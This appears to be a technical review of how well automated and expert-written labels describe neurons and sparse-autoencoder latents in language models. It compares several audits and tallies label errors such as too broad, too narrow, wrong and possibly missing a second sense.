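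The researchers tested each label's precision and recall. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and put each one into a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of these words or phrases on average. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether it fitted the label. On average, the label covered 50% of all the test items that activated the neuron. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision (78%) than the rest (62%).

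The recall figure depends on how many non-matching items the researchers put in the test, and it counts any activation above zero, however weak, so it doesn't mean that a typical label covers half of a neuron's normal activity. The simulation scores were almost unrelated to how well the labels did (a correlation of −0.1), partly because every label in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1.

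Huang and colleagues read 100 of the labels that failed to cover some activating text, to find out what each had left out. In at least six cases, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what its label described. For a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron responded about equally to both. Its label is too narrow but doesn't leave out a second meaning, because "the size of a change" covers both kinds of sentence.

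Another neuron, labelled "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and often failed to fire on days that didn't follow "on". The label is therefore too broad about days and leaves out the websites. The neuron arguably has two senses if it fires only on days and websites, but one phrase describes it if it fires on most words after "on".

In most of the other cases, the neuron fired on text that was unrelated to its label but still formed a coherent concept. This is the audits' most direct evidence that labels omit whole senses, and it comes from labels with unusually high scores. It doesn't give an omission rate, because Huang and colleagues chose these 100 labels knowing that they had missed something, and didn't report exactly how many cases made up the majority.

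Vague wording also makes omissions hard to count. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". If a neuron labelled "mentions of pizza and related food items" fires on cheese, readers could disagree about whether the label covers it.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether labels identify the neurons a model uses for a task. They copied the activations of neurons with similar labels from one prompt into another and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. For example, copying activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect.

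Arora and colleagues later got useful results from neuron labels, but they read the labels only after selecting neurons by their effect on the answer.

### Fifty latents checked by hand

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne audited the first 50 latents of a 16k-latent dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The order of latents in a dictionary is essentially arbitrary, so the first 50 should be about as representative as a random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote new labels for the latents using Delphi, so the results apply to the labels on Neuronpedia only if those have similar faults.

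To pass, a label had to account for most of the latent's activations in one or two brief sentences, with clear boundaries. It also had to allow for edge cases and weaker activations and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed (38%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 52%).

| Reason for failure | Labels | Could the label have a missing sense? |
|---|---|---|
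| Too broad or too narrow ("sensitivity") | 7 | Yes, if it leaves out an unrelated kind of text |
| Describes the input to a latent that is really about the output | 7 | Possibly, but varied inputs may share one role |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Apparently not in these two cases |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Unlikely |

The categories didn't include labels that leave out a second sense. Such labels are most likely to be among the seven sensitivity failures. For example, the label for latent 20 listed many tokens but didn't mention paragraph breaks, which an automated agent later identified as part of the pattern. If the tokens and the paragraph breaks have nothing in common except that they activate the latent, the label left out a second sense.

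The output failures are more likely to make a latent seem to have a second sense than to hide a real one. Latent 11 predicts that the next word will relate to applications, but Delphi's label described the preceding text. Many kinds of text can precede such a word, so a reader who looked only at the input might count several senses even though the latent has a single role.

The two latents with wrong labels each seem to have one sense. Delphi attributed latent 6 to the preposition "on", but it responds to nouns about television. Delphi described latent 36 as detecting "short substrings", but it responds to tokens ending in "u". One of the unclear labels, for latent 44, lists days of the week and time ranges in 89 words. The latent responds to dates and times in formal announcements of events, so the label is long but not incomplete.

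If all seven labels that failed on sensitivity omitted a sense, the share would be 14% of the sample, with a confidence interval of roughly 7% to 26%. The true share could be higher, because a label could pass the audit without covering every sense. For instance, the lock latent's label covers most of the texts that activate the latent but omits a second sense. Auditors might have caught the omission through the requirement about weaker activations, but only if they noticed the second sense themselves.

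### Why the experts' labels scored worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne also had interpretability researchers write labels by hand. The researchers could test their own texts on Neuronpedia and strengthen a latent to see how the model's output changed. The table gives average scores for 27 latents.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
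| An agent with experimental tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' labels had the highest overall score for only one latent. For example, Delphi's label for latent 1, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%, while the expert's label scored 59%. The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent. Since it includes everything in Delphi's label, a judge that applied both correctly should have done about as well with either.

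Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the added detail confuses the judge. The experts tried to account for weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones. This made their labels longer and harder to apply. Some of the labels also described an effect that the judge couldn't easily detect in a text. The expert's label for latent 11, which described the upcoming word, scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input.

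They conclude that the low scores are weak evidence that the dictionary limits how well labels can score, because many latents may have no clean description. But latent 1 has a simple pattern, and the expert's label for it still scored badly. The embedding scores also suggest that the judge model causes much of the problem. The embedding test has no judge model and measures whether a label's vector is more similar to the vectors of activating texts than to those of other texts. On this test, the experts were less than two percentage points behind. The test is cruder, but it doesn't require a model to follow detailed instructions.

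All three phrases that activate latent 1 mean "until now", so Delphi's label is too narrow but doesn't leave out a second sense. The judge would probably have similar trouble with a label that listed two unrelated senses. If so, selecting labels by detection score will tend to favor shorter ones that mention only the main sense.

The agent's behavior supports this. While investigating latent 7, it hypothesized that the latent was polysemantic and ran five rounds of tests on four theories. It then rephrased its label 45 times, raising its score by about 2%, without investigating further. As the researchers adjusted its instructions to improve its scores, its labels became more like Delphi's.

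### Three experts and one dictionary

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for auditing whole dictionaries and tested it on 16,384 latents from layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Three researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders each used it for about two hours. For each latent, they saw 20 texts drawn evenly from four parts of the activation range, along with three labels by different models, two of them from Neuronpedia.

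The experts first set aside pairs of latents that seemed to divide one concept arbitrarily. In one such pair, a latent fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a latent of its own. They sorted the remaining latents as follows:

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels fit the examples | 41 | 40 | 61 |
| The labels miss a shared pattern in the wording | 3 | 6 | 4 |
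| The labels miss a shared pattern in topic or tone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 | 20 | 25 |

Depending on the expert, the labels missed a shared pattern in 7% to 13% of cases, and the examples had no coherent pattern in 26% to 29%. These percentages don't describe the whole dictionary, because the tool chose typical latents first and then ambiguous ones. A classifier extended each expert's verdicts to the remaining latents and put 43% to 46% of the dictionary in the "no coherent pattern" category. But the classifier's verdicts agreed poorly with a slower review by one author (F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own verdicts).

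None of the categories fits a latent that has two clear senses but a label for only one, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic latents may need their own category. The label doesn't match all the examples, but no other single pattern covers them all either, so an expert would probably say that they have no coherent pattern. Some of the latents in the last row may therefore have senses that their labels leave out, though nobody has checked how many.

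When the researchers replaced the experts with a rule based on automated scores, the rule classified 58% of the latents in the last row, which have no coherent pattern, as well explained.

The experts also changed their minds. One saw that the labels for latent 10361 concerned something missing, found few matching examples, and marked the labels as inadequate. On a closer look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words, and reversed the decision. A hurried auditor could easily have counted those phrases as a second meaning.

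### Testing several hypotheses for one latent

A more active way to audit a label is to write new texts and see whether the latent fires on them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, describe an agent that does this while it writes a label. It can pursue several hypotheses at once, which should help with latents that have more than one sense. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the 10 texts that activate the latent most strongly and proposes several hypotheses.
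2. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the latent, and the system measures whether it does.
3. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another text.
4. It combines the hypotheses that it has accepted into a final description.

Han and colleagues tested this on 120 latents, 10 chosen at random from each of four layers in three models. The dictionaries were SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and a transcoder for Qwen3-4B. For comparison, GPT-5 also wrote ordinary labels from the same examples, the way Neuronpedia does. The table shows the published results averaged over the four layers.

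| Model | Generation, ordinary label | Generation, SAGE | Prediction, ordinary label | Prediction, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

For the generation score, a new text counts as a success if it activates the latent at more than half of the latent's highest recorded activation. The prediction score works like OpenAI's simulation score.

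SAGE roughly doubled the generation scores but improved the prediction scores much less, as more precise labels would. If a label is too broad, the writer produces many texts that don't activate the latent, so narrowing the label raises the generation score a lot. Adding a missing sense would do little for the generation score, which doesn't test for omissions, but should improve predictions on texts with that sense. SAGE also has an advantage on generation because it refines its labels with a very similar test.

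Han and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 latents ended up with more than one accepted hypothesis. That number would need checking before anyone used it as a multi-sense rate. The instructions call for hypotheses about different aspects of a latent, including at least one about what does not activate it, so several accepted hypotheses can describe one sense. All the initial hypotheses also come from the 10 strongest examples, so they would miss the lock latent's second sense.

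The paper's four main examples of corrected labels make the description more precise, and none adds a clear second sense:

- A Qwen latent labelled as English contractions with "n't" fires on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".
- A GPT-OSS latent labelled as terrestrial habitats and animals responds mainly to the word "terrestrial" and pieces of it.
- A Gemma latent labelled as Java exceptions responds mainly to the string "IllegalArgument".
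- A Gemma latent labelled as synchronization between threads, especially with locks, fires on locking code in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

The last one is a real latent for lock-handling code. The agent looked for a second sense in ordinary uses of "lock" and didn't find one.

An appendix gives seven more descriptions, and one seems to combine unrelated things. That latent fires on the word "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". Its spelling pattern is hard to state, since "Amsterdam" and "hamster" don't activate it. The appendix doesn't include an ordinary label for this latent, so we can't tell whether that label would have left something out.

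The later agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) comes closer to counting senses. It tests each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. If hypotheses with different meanings have comparable support, it flags the latent as polysemantic and reports all of them. Running the agent on a random sample of latents would give an estimate of how often they have multiple senses, and comparing the results with stored labels would show how often the labels omit one. The estimate might be too low, because a weak or rare sense might not have "comparable" support.

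*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two further corrections to Neuronpedia labels. A latent labelled as instructions for web development responds to the programming language Dart, and one labelled as third-person singular verbs responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written from the old labels did not activate either latent. The paper treats the second label as a hallucination, but "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label is better described as far too broad.

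### Labels that conflict with other evidence

Researchers sometimes find bad labels while using latents for something else. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 113 datasets and looked for the one latent that best predicted the answers in each, which let them compare the latent's label with the dataset's subject.

Latent 50817 in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B separated Italian examples from others with an AUC of 0.989 on a dataset about Italy. GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues call this label incorrect, which is the most likely explanation if the names GPT-4o saw were Italian. But the dataset can't show whether the latent also fires on researchers from other countries. If it does, the latent has two senses, and the label leaves out the Italian one.

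The same dictionary has a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, so its label is too broad.

But a latent can match a dataset well without having the sense that the dataset tests for. Another latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fires mainly on periods and other punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a period. Someone who trusted the AUC might have added "AI-written text" to the label as a second sense.

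*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to write labels for latents, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. A person reviewed 100 cases in which a judge had given the trained model's label the lowest score, and attributed 43.5% of them to Neuronpedia labels that were partly or completely wrong. For example, one latent fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but Neuronpedia labels it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The trained model correctly described it as marking contrasts.

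Some of the partly wrong labels may omit senses. The 43.5% figure is weak evidence about labels in general, because the sample contains only cases where two labels disagreed completely, and bad labels are most likely in those cases.

### A latent that fires on almost half of all inputs

Latent 5132, from layer 8 of a GPT-2 dictionary, is a more extreme case. Neuronpedia labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It is active on 47.5% of inputs, and in Ait Hou and Hwa's tests it failed to separate the meanings of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell".

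The latent responds to 232 different words, so it can't be tracking the form of any one of them, which is evidence against their conclusion that it represents word form. It also fires often enough to count as dense, so it may not be tracking words at all.

The label clearly leaves out most of what activates this latent, but nobody has shown that the remaining activity contains a second pattern that a reader could describe. The label may therefore or may not be missing a second meaning. Intensifying words may be one real meaning among several, or just what the strongest examples happened to have in common.

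Zhang and Wang found that the 10 most frequently active latents in a dictionary typically account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for more than 30% in some dictionaries. The latents that contribute most also tend to be harder to interpret. An audit that gives every latent equal weight could therefore understate how much of a model's activity has a misleading label.

### What experts add in their notes

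Human experts' labels also have gaps. In McCann's reanalysis of 722 hand-labelled latents, 39 notes qualify a label. These are 56% of all the notes but cover only 5% of the latents. As an estimate of how often labels omit something, 56% is too high because experts were presumably more likely to write a note when a label seemed inadequate. The 5% is too low because they could leave the note blank even when a label was incomplete.

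The qualifications also point to different errors. "Includes" suggests that the label leaves something out. "Except" suggests that it is too broad, as do the notes that limit "plural nouns" to scientific contexts. Other notes on that label add that the latent predicts "are" or "were". This describes an effect on the output, and a latent that detects plural nouns and promotes plural verbs still has one sense.

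McCann is mainly concerned that different latents often have the same label. The 722 latents have only 235 distinct labels, and 82% share theirs with at least one other latent. These latents come from a project that studied subject-verb agreement, among other tasks, so labels about grammar are probably more common than in a random sample. Even so, a shared label is a reason to look for missing details, because latents with the same label may differ in ways the label leaves out.

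### Sorting the errors

The table sorts the individual cases from these audits. It leaves out long or unclear labels whose content was correct.

| Unit | Label | What the researchers found | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neuron | small or minor changes | Also fires on large changes | Too narrow |
| GPT-2 XL neuron | days of the week | Days and websites after "on" | Too broad, perhaps a missing sense |
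| Gemma latent 1 | "so far" | Also "thus far" and "to date" | Too narrow |
| Gemma latent 6 | the preposition "on" | Nouns about television | Wrong |
| Gemma latent 11 | patterns in the input | Anticipates words about applications | Wrong |
| Gemma latent 20 | a list of tokens | Also paragraph breaks | Perhaps a missing sense |
| Gemma latent 36 | short substrings | Tokens ending in "u" | Too broad |
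| Qwen latent | contractions with "n't" | Only "can't" | Too broad |
| GPT-OSS latent | terrestrial habitats and animals | The word "terrestrial" | Too broad |
| Gemma latent | Java exceptions | "IllegalArgument" | Too broad |
| Gemma latent | thread synchronization | Locking constructs in code | Too broad |
| Latent 1943 | web development | The Dart language | Too broad |
| Latent 31936 | third-person singular verbs | "Hates" in film titles | Too broad |
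| Llama latent | technical terms | Phrases that mark a contrast | Wrong |
| Gemma latent | living rooms | The phrase in English, not French | Too broad |
| Gemma latent 50817 | names of researchers | Italian concepts | Wrong, or a missing sense |
| GPT-2 latent 5132 | intensifying words | Fires on nearly half of inputs | Too narrow, senses unknown |

Eight of the 17 labels are too broad. Three might leave out a sense, but none of those three is a clear case. These counts don't show that missing senses are rare, because researchers chose most of the examples to illustrate a method, and those methods tend to find one kind of error. For seven of the eight labels that are too broad, the researchers tested texts that fitted the label and found that the latent didn't fire. Like the generation score, this kind of test can show that a label is too broad or wrong, but it can't reveal a missing sense.

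To find a missing sense, researchers have to start from texts that activate the unit and look for those the label doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues did this for neurons, and most of the errors they read involved other coherent concepts. The latent audits that covered the whole activation range had no category for a second sense. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 50 latents would be a good place to add one, since each already has a Delphi label and a human label to compare.
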